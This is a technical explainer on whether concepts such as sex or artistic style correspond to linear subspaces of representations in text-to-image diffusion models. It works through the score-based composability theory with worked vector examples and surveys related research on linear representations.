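# Concepts as linear subspaces of representations in text-to-image models

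## Background: text-to-image models, vectors and concept directions

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools produce 4 billion images a week. The model assigns each prompt a long list of numbers, called a representation, which determines the distribution of pictures it produces. Many researchers think that high-level properties of the picture, called concepts, correspond to particular directions in the space of representations, or to small sets of directions that together make up a subspace. Examples of concepts are a person's sex, an animal's species and the artistic style. If these researchers are right, changing the representation only along the style directions would change the picture's style and nothing else.

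Researchers first proposed the idea for words, where it worked well for some relations and badly for others.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the image models in this line of research are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a plain account of the procedure. A digital picture is already a list of numbers, one for the intensity of each colour at each pixel, which makes about 3.1 million numbers for a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Write y₀ for a clean picture and ε for an equally long list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. The noisy version of the picture at step t is

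yₜ = a·y₀ + σ·ε, with a² + σ² = 1.

At the early steps a is close to 1 and the picture looks almost clean. By the last step, often the thousandth, a is close to 0 and only static remains. During training, a neural network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the picture's caption, and predicts the noise ε. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

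Generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise given the user's prompt, removes a little of it, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until the picture is clean. The same prompt gives a different picture for each starting noise. To see the effect of an edit, researchers therefore use the same random seed for the runs with and without it, so that the edit is the only difference.

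The prompt is also converted into numbers. A separate network, the text encoder, turns it into a vector or a sequence of vectors, which the denoising network takes as input at every step. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and other systems of their generation used encoders such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, or the language model T5. More recent designs use larger language models. *SeFi-Image* (2026), for instance, describes a system that takes its text vectors from several layers of the language model inside Qwen3-VL, on the grounds that such a model handles long prompts, counting and spatial relations better. To save computation, Stable Diffusion also compresses the picture into a much smaller array and runs the whole noising and denoising procedure on that array, so the "image" in the mathematics is the compressed array.

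One prompt thus produces vectors in several places: the text encoder's output, the denoising network's activations (its intermediate vectors) and the predicted noise. A concept might have a clear direction in one of these places but not in another.

The predicted noise is also related to the score, and much of the theory depends on this relation. The score of a probability distribution over images is the gradient of the log probability density with respect to the image. For each number in the image, it gives the rate at which the log density rises as that number rises, so it points towards more probable images. For a known clean picture y₀, the noisy picture yₜ follows a bell curve with centre a·y₀ and standard deviation σ, so its log density is −|yₜ − a·y₀|²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The gradient of this is −(yₜ − a·y₀)/σ², which equals −ε/σ because yₜ − a·y₀ is σ·ε.

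The network is not given y₀, and the same noisy picture could have come from many clean ones. The output that minimizes squared error is the average of ε over all of them, and the corresponding average of −ε/σ is the score of the overall distribution of noisy pictures. The score is therefore the predicted noise multiplied by −1/σ. This factor changes with the noise level (it is about −1.7 at σ = 0.6 and about −1.1 at σ = 0.9), but at any one step it is the same for every prompt, so the noise predictions at that step span the same line or plane as the scores.

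All this describes an ideal network. Ho and Salimans (2022) caution in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the output of an ordinary neural network need not be the gradient of any function. A real model gives only an estimate of the score.

*On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (Feng et al., 2026) recounts that the field has moved from an older network design, the U-Net, to transformers, and that many systems now use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity along a straight path from noise to picture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists four standard prediction targets: noise, clean picture, score and velocity. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalence of flow matching and diffusion when the noise is Gaussian, and applies a score-based technique to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev with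 modest adjustments. On the straight path yₜ = (1 − t)·y₀ + t·ε, the velocity ε − y₀ equals (ε − yₜ)/(1 − t). If the network is given two prompts with the same noisy picture, the yₜ terms cancel when one velocity is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the velocities equals the difference between the two noise predictions divided by 1 − t.

One more ingredient is guidance. A network that simply follows the prompt's noise prediction tends to produce pictures with only a loose relation to the prompt. Ho and Salimans's remedy was to blank out the conditioning information at random during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the program runs the network twice at each step and combines the results:

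guided prediction = e(∅) + s·[e(x) − e(∅)],

where e(x) is the predicted noise for prompt x, e(∅) the prediction for an empty prompt, and s the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1 it extrapolates: it starts from the empty-prompt prediction, goes through the prompted one and continues along the same line. If one entry is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. According to *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026), this can improve adherence to the prompt at the cost of diversity. So the standard way of running these models already subtracts one prediction from another and treats the difference as a direction to move in, although that direction stands for the whole prompt and not for any single concept.

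### Vectors, subspaces and projection

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (3, 4). Adding two vectors means adding them entry by entry, and scaling a vector means multiplying every entry by the same number. A vector with two or three entries can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. The same rules for adding and scaling apply to vectors with three million entries, even though they can't be drawn this way.

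The multiples of a nonzero vector form a line through the origin. Researchers who study concepts call such a line a direction, and moving one way along it might correspond to "more male" and the other way to "more female". The span of several vectors is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding them, and any such set is a subspace. Its dimension is the smallest number of vectors that span it. Two arrows in three-dimensional space span a plane, which has dimension two, unless one is a multiple of the other, in which case they span a line. A concept with two values might need one direction, while artistic style might need many.

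The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries: (3, 4)·(2, 1) = 6 + 4 = 10. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. The orthogonal projection of a vector onto a subspace is the point of the subspace nearest to it, and what is left over is orthogonal to the subspace. For a direction d the formula is

projection of v onto d = [(v·d)/(d·d)]·d.

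If v = (3, 4) and d = (2, 1), then v·d = 10 and d·d = 5, so the projection of v onto d is (10/5)·(2, 1) = (4, 2). The remainder is (3, 4) − (4, 2) = (−1, 2). Its dot product with d is −2 + 2 = 0, so it is at right angles to d. Now let d represent a concept, and let w = (−1, −3) be a second vector with the value of that concept we want v to have. The projection of w onto d is (−2, −1). Adding this to the remainder of v gives (−3, 1), which has the same component along d as w and the same component at right angles to d as v.

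To project a vector onto a subspace of two or more dimensions, one can project it onto each of a set of orthogonal vectors that span the subspace and add the results. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) span the same plane as the orthogonal vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Projecting (3, 4, 2) onto each of the orthogonal vectors and adding the results gives (3, 0, 0) + (0, 4, 0) = (3, 4, 0), the correct projection onto the plane. Doing the same with the original pair gives (3, 0, 0) + (3.5, 3.5, 0) = (6.5, 3.5, 0), which is wrong because the two vectors overlap and the sum counts the overlap twice. The differences between real prompts nearly always overlap in this way, so they have to be replaced by orthogonal vectors with the same span first.

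### From word vectors to a named hypothesis

The best-known case of a concept as a direction comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word on the basis of the company it keeps in a large body of text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and co-authors reported regularities of the following kind:

king − queen ≈ man − woman.

Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels what the two words share. Subtracting "queen" from "king" removes royalty, and subtracting "woman" from "man" removes common humanity. The two differences are roughly the same vector, which can be read as a direction for sex. Subtracting that vector from "king" should therefore give a vector close to "queen".

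Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, built a method around one explanation of why subtracting word vectors works. They started from ratios of probabilities. In their corpus, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely, while "water" and "fashion", which do not separate the two words, had ratios close to 1. They then looked for word vectors such that the dot product of a context word's vector with the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" gives the logarithm of that word's ratio. Vector differences correspond to probability ratios because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. If swapping "king" for "queen" changes the probability of every context word by about the same factor as swapping "man" for "woman", the two vector differences must be about equal. This explanation depends on facts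 about word use that may hold for some relations but not others.

The usual test was a set of 19,544 analogy questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", which a program answers by computing b − a + c and finding the nearest word. GloVe's vectors got 75.0% of them right. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, suspected that this test overstated how well the method works, because two categories about capitals and countries made up more than half of its questions about meaning. They wrote a larger and more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions on 40 relations. The GloVe vectors they trained themselves scored 80.4% on the old test and 28.5% on BATS, and since the vectors were the same, the drop must come from the questions.

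Gladkova and colleagues also tested a second type of embedding, based on word counts. Accuracy on pairs of country and capital reached 79% at the best setting, but it was only about 25% on pairs of male and female words such as "actor" and "actress", the relation in the famous example. The scoring also excluded the three words in the question as possible answers, which prevented some of the method's most likely mistakes. But a wrong answer does not prove that the embedding lacks the information. As Gladkova and colleagues note, it may capture the relation in a form that adding and subtracting vectors cannot reliably retrieve.

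Researchers later applied the idea to larger networks, where it became known as the "linear representation hypothesis". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to 1976, when psychologists used it for the proposal that people place numbers along an imaginary line in the mind. Its present sense dates from 2022, when Nelson Elhage and co-authors popularised the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. By the survey's count from Google Scholar, two new papers used the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, for a total of 612 including three from before 2022.

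These numbers measure how widely the term has spread, not how much evidence has accumulated. Lee and colleagues find that a substantial fraction of the papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method, without testing it. They also take GloVe's two scores as a sign that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the model, the concept and the test data. The term now covers several claims, some much stronger than others.

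### The question for image models

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, report that the prompt "a portrait of a mathematician" makes Stable Diffusion produce pictures of men almost every time. The prompt does not mention sex, but its representation evidently leans strongly towards male.

The skew towards men extends beyond mathematicians. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, and a face classifier labelled 76.4% of them male. Depending on the model, men made up 97 to 100% of the programmers and 82 to 99% of the scientists, although women hold 48% of scientist jobs in the United States. The male share was 77.0% in the oldest model, 81.0% in the third and 70.1% in the newest. The classifier is crude, but it agreed with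 a human reviewer on 48 of 50 sample pictures, so its errors could not account for a skew of this size. Models sometimes skew towards women instead. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six open models on hospital professions and found that all six drew every nurse as a woman and most surgeons as men, while one of them, FLUX.1-dev, drew more women than men in most roles.

A user can write "a female mathematician" instead, but new wording changes the whole representation, so the sitter's age, the pose or the room may change along with the sex. The worked example above suggests finding the part of the representation that encodes sex, replacing it and keeping the rest. Wang and colleagues made this edit to the mathematician prompt's representation and obtained both men and women. For the edit to work in general, some part of the vector would have to encode sex and nothing else, whether the prompt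 is about a mathematician, a nurse or a deer.

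## Stating the claim exactly: what "concepts are subspaces" commits a model to

Wang and colleagues turn this requirement into a definition. They first specify what a concept is and how a prompt relates to it, starting from how the training data came about.

### Concepts and concept distributions

Someone makes a picture Y, and a person looks at it and writes a caption X. Wang and colleagues write C for everything about the picture that matters for the caption. C includes whether the picture shows a mathematician and whether that person is a man, but not whether the fourteenth pixel is red. A text-to-image model works in the opposite direction, from caption to picture, and its distribution of pictures also goes through C:

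p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | c) p(c | x) dc.

In words, a prompt x makes some contents c more likely than others, and each content has its own distribution of pictures. The formula assumes that the prompt and the picture are related only through the content C.

A concept variable Z is any quantity whose value follows from C, and the concept is the set of values that Z can take. Since C contains far too many concepts to list, Wang and colleagues keep only a set that is sufficient for the prompt. A set is sufficient if, once you know the values of its concepts, the prompt adds no further information about C: p(c | x, z) = p(c | z). Their example is the prompt "A nurse", for which profession is sufficient. The prompt makes a hospital background likely, but only because nurses tend to work in hospitals, so knowing the profession tells you as much about the background as the prompt does. With a sufficient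 set the integral becomes a sum:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z) p(z | x).

The prompt now matters only through p(z | x), the probabilities it gives to concept values. This is the prompt's concept distribution, written Qₓ. A prompt that names a value puts nearly all the probability on that value, while the prompt "a person" spreads it over male and female.

A representation only has to fix the distribution of pictures, and Qₓ is enough to do that, so Wang and colleagues define the representation on concept distributions and set Rep(x) = Rep(Qₓ). Two prompts with the same concept distribution must therefore have the same representation, however different their wording. A text encoder generally gives different vectors to different wordings, so its raw output fits the definition only approximately. The definition also assigns vectors to distributions that no prompt expresses, such as 37% women and 12%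 watercolours. The theory needs these vectors because adding and subtracting prompt vectors usually gives a vector that belongs to no prompt.

### Arithmetic composability

Take two concepts Z and W, say sex and style. A representation is arithmetically composable with respect to them if there are fixed vector spaces R_Z and R_W such that, for every concept distribution of the form Q(z, w) = Q_Z(z)·Q_W(w),

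Rep(Q_Z Q_W) = Rep_Z(Q_Z) + Rep_W(Q_W),

where the first term always lies in R_Z and the second in R_W.

The product form means that the two concepts are independent. If half the pictures show women and a fifth are paintings, then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% must be paintings of women. The prompt "either a photo of a man or a painting of a woman" breaks this condition. It might give each sex and each style a probability of 50%, but it should never produce a painting of a man. If sex and style were independent, 25% of the pictures would be paintings of men. The definition does not constrain the vector of such a prompt. A prompt that names both values, such as "a painting of a woman", always has the product form, because all the probability is on one combination.

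The definition also applies to one pair of concepts at a time, so a representation may be composable for sex and style but not for sex and species. Wang and colleagues prove that the score is composable when the images satisfy causal separability, which roughly means that each concept affects its own part of the image.

### What follows from the definition

Keep the distribution of styles fixed and change the distribution of sexes from Q_Z to Q′_Z. The style terms cancel:

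Rep(Q′_Z Q_W) − Rep(Q_Z Q_W) = Rep_Z(Q′_Z) − Rep_Z(Q_Z).

Style does not appear on the right-hand side. Changing a man into a woman must therefore shift the vector by the same amount, in length as well as direction, whether the picture is a photo, a woodcut or an oil painting. Suppose a model gives these vectors:

| | Photo | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| Man | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Woman | (2, 0, 0) | ? |

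The shift from man to woman is (2, 0, 0) in photos, so the painting of a woman must be at (0, 3, 0) + (2, 0, 0) = (2, 3, 0). If you measure its vector and get (2, 3, 1) instead, the discrepancy is

(2, 3, 1) − (2, 0, 0) − (0, 3, 0) + (0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1).

This is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show how it fits into any table of this kind. They code the two values of each concept as s = ±1 and c = ±1 and write

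r(s, c) = r₀ + s·r_S + c·r_C + s·c·r_SC.

Here r₀ is the average of the four vectors, r_S and r_C are the main effects of the two concepts, and r_SC is a quarter of the interaction as computed above. Every table of four vectors has exactly one such expansion, so writing the vectors this way adds no assumption. Switching the first concept from −1 to +1 moves the vector by 2r_S + 2c·r_SC. This shift depends on the second concept only through the r_SC term, so composability for two binary concepts requires r_SC = 0. Composability imposes more conditions on larger tables. Ten species and ten styles give 100 combinations, but only 19 vectors can be chosen freely: one starting point, nine shifts for species and nine for style.

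A good overall fit can hide an interaction. In the example, the additive table with the smallest squared error misses each of the four vectors by 0.25 in the third entry. These squared errors sum to 0.25, while the squared distances of the four vectors from their average sum to 13.75, so the additive table explains 1 − 0.25/13.75, or about 98%, of the variance. Yet the shift from man to woman is (2, 0, 0) in photos and (2, 0, 1) in paintings, and these directions are 27 degrees apart. The percentage also depends on the units. Multiplying the third entry of every vector by ten lowers the explained variance to 72%, although an interaction of exactly zero would stay zero.

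In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) address part of this problem by rescaling the vectors so that a few dominant directions can't inflate the score. They tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into vectors. An additive fit explained 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. So additivity is a real tendency in these encoders, but it is far from exact.

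The definition also gives meaning to vectors that match no prompt. Since Q_Z and Q_W can be any distributions, the sum of their vectors represents a definite combination of concepts even if nobody could put it into words. But some points of R_Z may not be the vector of any distribution, and the definition gives those points no meaning. Wang and colleagues tested one such case by averaging the scores of "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" and using the result to replace the sex component of another prompt. The samples were androgynous figures. When they instead took the sex component from "person" to edit the mathematician prompt, the samples included both men and women. The midpoint between two vectors is therefore not, in general, the vector of a 50–50 distribution. The definition does not require it to be, since Rep_Z can be any function of the probabilities.

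### What does not follow

The subspaces need not be orthogonal. In a second, two-dimensional table, the entries are man/photo (0, 0), woman/photo (2, 0), man/painting (1, 3) and woman/painting (3, 3). The shift from man to woman is (2, 0) in both styles, so the interaction is zero. But the shift from photo to painting is (1, 3), about 72 degrees from the man-to-woman shift.

This matters if you edit by projection. To turn the painted man into a woman, you might replace his component along the sex direction with that of the photographed woman. Removing his component, (1, 0), from (1, 3) leaves (0, 3), and adding hers, (2, 0), gives (2, 3) instead of (3, 3), because the component you removed was part of the style. Adding the shift (2, 0) to (1, 3) gives (3, 3), and so does projection if the reference is a painted woman. Replacing a component with that of an arbitrary reference therefore requires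 orthogonality as well as additivity.

Uselis and colleagues derive orthogonality from stronger premises. They assume that a linear classifier for each concept is trained on only some of the combinations, yet must classify all of them correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set it was trained on. For binary concepts and a standard training method, these premises imply that the vectors are additive and that the shifts for different concepts are orthogonal. The proof does not constrain the angles between values of a single concept, such as red and blue. In the pretrained encoders, the average cosine between directions for different concepts was about 0.1, so the directions were close to orthogonal on average.

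A concept can also span more than one direction. According to Lee and colleagues, several studies found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle. A circle spans two dimensions, and the vector from one month to the next changes around it. For example, the step from January to February is at right angles to the step from April to May. The circle is still compatible with composability, as long as changing another concept moves the whole circle without turning or stretching it.

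Again assuming causal separability, Wang and colleagues prove that when the representation is the score, a concept with L values needs at most L − 1 dimensions at any given image. Sex, treated as having two values, therefore needs only one. They warn that this bound may fail for other representations. For example, sex would take up a plane if "a man" were at (0, 0), "a woman" at (2, 0) and an even mixture of the two at (1, 1).

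Some concepts have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. represent a feature such as "is an animal" as a vector, and a concept with several categories as a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or pyramid.

Even when the values of a concept lie on a line, they need not be evenly spaced. "Child", "adult" and "elderly" could be at positions 0, 1 and 10. The line also does not determine where one value ends and the next begins. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) therefore gives each attribute a threshold as well as a direction, so that the attribute corresponds to everything on one side of a boundary.

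Finally, the direction that detects a concept may not be the direction that changes it. A linear classifier, often called a probe, multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds up the results. In the second table, a probe that detects sex regardless of style must have weights whose dot product with the shift for style, (1, 3), is zero. The weights (3, −1) meet this condition and give 0 for both men and 6 for both women. But adding a multiple of these weights, (2, −2/3), to the vector of the painted man adds 10/9 of the shift for sex and subtracts 2/9 of the shift for style. This slightly overshoots on sex and also moves the picture 22% of the way from painting back to photo.

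### Other meanings of "linear"

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers still do not agree on how to formulate the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings:

- **Subspace:** the differences between pairs such as "king" and "queen" all lie in one common subspace.
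- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read off the probability of a concept's value.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the value of the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then relate these meanings in a language model. Such a model turns the text so far into a context vector λ, gives each possible next word y a vector γ(y), and uses a softmax, which makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·[γ("queen") − γ("king")]. If all male–female pairs of words differ by positive multiples of one vector, that vector serves as the weights of a probe on λ. So the subspace meaning for words implies the measurement meaning for contexts.

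To intervene on sex, you need to add a vector to λ that has a positive dot product with the male–female difference between words and a zero dot product with the difference for every concept that can vary independently of sex, such as English versus French. Adding it raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

Park and colleagues require only that the differences between paired representations share a direction, so "queen" minus "king" may be longer than "woman" minus "man". Wang and colleagues also require the differences to have the same length. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) calls the first condition directional linearity and the second additive linearity. It contrasts both with linear separability, which requires only that a linear classifier can tell a concept's values apart.

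Separability is a much weaker property. Suppose a model represents men at (0, 0) in photos and (0, 10) in paintings, and women at (1, 5) in photos and (1, −5) in paintings. The first coordinate separates men from women perfectly. But the shift from man to woman is (1, 5) in photos and (1, −15) in paintings, almost the opposite direction. So a successful probe doesn't show that one fixed edit will work everywhere.

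Sonthalia and colleagues looked for common directions in 46 image encoders. For the change from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within each kind of picture, they paired examples of "two" with similar examples of "three", and in every case the differences in representation pointed the same way more than random differences did. A direction found in one kind of picture carried over to another in only 47% of cases. For the change from dry to wet, the figures were 98% within a kind of picture and 18% across kinds. The test was lenient, since cosines as low as 0.03 could count as a match. A text-to-image model may do better, because its prompts state the shared concept in words. But many of these encoders had a direction for "one more" only within a particular kind of picture, which composability rules out.

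The hypothesis also has a strong and a weak version, a distinction Lee and colleagues take from Smith. The circles of days and months are counterexamples to the strong version, in which a network represents all its features as directions. The weak version, in which a network represents some of its features this way, is hard to refute. Arithmetic composability differs from both because it concerns a specific pair of concepts in a specific representation, and it allows each concept a whole subspace rather than a single direction.

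### Why angles need an inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a general reason for keeping these meanings apart. At some points inside a network, one can multiply every vector by an invertible matrix and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the network's output stays exactly the same. This is possible, for example, with the queries and keys of an attention layer, which determine how much each part of the input draws on the others. The original and modified networks compute the same function, so a property that differs between them cannot be a property of that function.

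If we apply the matrix that sends (x, y) to (x − y/3, y) to the second table, the four vectors become (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). The shifts for sex and style, which were 72 degrees apart, are now at right angles. To give the same outputs as before, the probe's weights have to change from (3, −1) to (3, 0), so they now point along the shift for sex. The interaction is zero in both versions.

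Shifts and probes therefore transform differently. If an invertible matrix A acts on the representation, a shift v becomes Av, while a probe's weights w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to keep the probe's outputs the same. A computer stores both as lists of equal length, so it is easy to treat them as the same kind of object. A subspace is a third kind, because it has no length and, unless it is a line, singles out no direction. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can turn probe weights into shifts consistently under all invertible matrices, except the rule that maps everything to zero.

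The missing ingredient is an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one choice among infinitely many. Yao and colleagues therefore want every claim about representations to come with a group, a collection of transformations that count as mere changes of description:

| Changes that count as mere redescription | Properties that remain meaningful |
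|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a constant shift of all vectors | Spans, dimensions, whether one subspace contains another |
| Only rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and constant shifts | Also angles, cosines and orthogonality |
| The same without scaling | Also lengths and the size of an edit |

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network's weights are facts about that network. But they argue that these angles then describe only a single training run, and that anyone drawing a more general conclusion has to show that the same angles recur in other runs.

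The objection has more force for the predicted noise in a diffusion model. This prediction is the denoising network's output, so rewriting the network without changing its function leaves the prediction unchanged, and the ordinary dot product on it is well defined. That dot product may still not separate concepts. In a system like Stable Diffusion, the coordinates also depend on the network that compresses the picture.

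### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues had already proposed an inner product for language models. The softmax uses only the products λ·γ(y), so multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ changes no probability, and training gives no basis for choosing between the versions. They therefore choose an inner product on semantic grounds, requiring concepts that can vary independently to be orthogonal, and call it a causal inner product.

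To estimate it, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their entries vary together. The assumption does not single out this formula. It leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for convenience.

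To see how the formula works, let the vectors in the second table now stand for four words: "king" (0, 0), "queen" (2, 0), "roi" (1, 3) and "reine" (3, 3). The covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 2.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1/3) and (−1/3, 5/9). Multiplying the inverse by the male–female difference (2, 0) gives (2, −2/3). The dot product of this with the English–French difference (1, 3) is 2 − 2 = 0, so the two concepts are orthogonal under the new inner product. Adding (2, −2/3) to a context's vector raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The inner product therefore converts the direction that separates words by sex into the vector that changes the sex of the next word.

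Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Most directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product. When they added the male–female vector to the context "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

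The orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee and colleagues point out that later work found random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance can make vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts they represent cannot vary independently. Testing the effect of adding a vector avoids this problem because it measures what the model does.

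The method also depends on pairs of single words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that no pair of words captures truthfulness, and that the pair "king" and "queen" could equally stand for words beginning with k and q or for neighbouring playing cards.

A more basic restriction is that the theory covers only a language model's last layer, where the softmax combines context vectors with word vectors. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and a new co-author, extends the theory to other softmax models, including CLIP. It concludes that a single flat geometry is not enough, because the same step can change the output probabilities a lot from one starting point and very little from another. It also calls adding a probe's weights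 directly to a representation a "type mismatch". Its alternative is to convert the representation into the probability-weighted average of the output vectors, add the probe's weights, and convert back.

They tried both methods on MetaCLIP 2, a newer version of CLIP, by moving the caption "a photo of one cat" towards "dog". With direct addition, a picture of a cat and a dog together became the best match partway through, whereas the new method moved probability straight from pictures of cats to pictures of dogs. The new method and the causal inner product both require a softmax over a list of possible outputs, so neither applies directly to the score of a diffusion model, which does not choose its picture from a list.

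## The score as the representation: why it has concept subspaces, and when it does not

Wang and colleagues take as their representation the score of the distribution of pictures that a prompt produces:

s[x](y) = ∇ log p(y | x),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the picture y. For a concept distribution Q that no prompt expresses, they replace p(y | x) with the average of p(y | z, w), weighted by Q.

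Using the score as the representation requires no new training, because a diffusion model already predicts noise that is a multiple of the score. The score also determines the output distribution, as a representation must. If two densities have the same score everywhere, their logarithms differ only by a constant, and that constant is zero because both densities integrate to 1.

This argument assumes that no empty gap divides the pictures. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) points out that if a distribution consists of two groups with nothing in between, the score does not determine their relative sizes. Adding Gaussian noise closes the gap, because every possible picture then has positive density. The noisy distribution determines the clean one, so in principle the score at any positive noise level is enough.

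### A different subspace at every noisy image

The score is a function that assigns to every picture y a vector in Rᵐ, where m is the number of entries in the picture. The space R_Z that composability requires for a concept Z is therefore a space of functions, and a computer cannot project onto it directly. But generating a picture only requires the score at the current noisy picture y, so Wang and colleagues work with R_Z(y), the subspace of Rᵐ spanned by the values that the functions in R_Z take at y.

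The noise formulas give a concrete idea of what it contains. In the score for a known clean picture, −(yₜ − a·y₀)/σ², replace y₀ with ŷ(x), the average of all clean pictures that could have led to yₜ, weighted by their probability given the prompt x. When you subtract one prompt's score from another's at the same noisy picture, yₜ cancels:

s[x₁](yₜ) − s[x₀](yₜ) = (a/σ²)·[ŷ(x₁) − ŷ(x₀)].

So the direction for sex is the picture obtained by subtracting the average clean picture for "a man" from the average clean picture for "a woman", given what is already visible through the noise. If a face is emerging at the top left, most of the difference will be there. Because another random seed puts the face somewhere else and later steps bring out finer detail, a program has to compute the direction again at every step instead of reusing one computed in advance.

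This does not conflict with composability, which compares prompts only at the same noisy picture.

### Causal separability

The score is not composable for every pair of concepts. Wang and colleagues prove that it is if the pictures are causally separable with respect to the two concepts Z and W. This means that one can compute three quantities Y_Z, Y_W and ξ from the picture Y such that

Y = g(Y_Z, Y_W, ξ), with g invertible and differentiable, and

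p(y_Z, y_W, ξ | z, w) = p(y_Z | z)·p(y_W | w)·p(ξ).

The first line means that the three parts can be put back together without loss. The second means that Z affects only the first part, W affects only the second, and the parts are independent of one another given the concept values.

A part can be a property of the picture, such as brightness, rather than a region. Suppose a picture has a single pixel with only a red and a green intensity. The time of day affects only its brightness, √(red² + green²), and the kind of paint affects only its hue, the angle between the vector (red, green) and the red axis. Both concepts change both intensities, but the picture is still separable because brightness and hue together determine the pixel.

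Separability also implies something that is easier to judge by eye. If you divide the density of a picture given "male" by its density given "female", with w the same in both, everything that depends on w cancels:

p(y | male, w) / p(y | female, w) = p(y_Z | male) / p(y_Z | female).

Evidence of sex in the picture must therefore be equally strong whatever the value of the other concept. If the other concept is style, a beard must be as strong evidence of sex in a woodcut as in a photo.

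### Why the scores add

The proof that separability makes the score composable takes a few lines. Rewriting the density of the parts as a density of the picture introduces a factor J(y), which records how much g stretches or squeezes volume around y. It does not depend on the concepts:

p(y | z, w) = p(y_Z | z)·p(y_W | w)·p(ξ)·J(y).

Now average over a concept distribution of the form Q_Z·Q_W. Since z and w are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Write p_Z(y) for the average of p(y_Z | z) over Q_Z, and p_W(y) for the average of p(y_W | w) over Q_W. The density of the picture is then

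p_Z(y)·p_W(y)·p(ξ)·J(y).

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

s[Q_Z Q_W](y) = s_Z[Q_Z](y) + s_W[Q_W](y) + s₀(y).

The last term, the gradient of log[p(ξ)·J(y)], belongs to neither concept and is the same for every prompt. Subtracting the score of a fixed baseline distribution that also has product form removes this term and leaves one term for Z and one for W, as arithmetic composability requires. In practice nobody has to choose a baseline, because it cancels out of the edited score.

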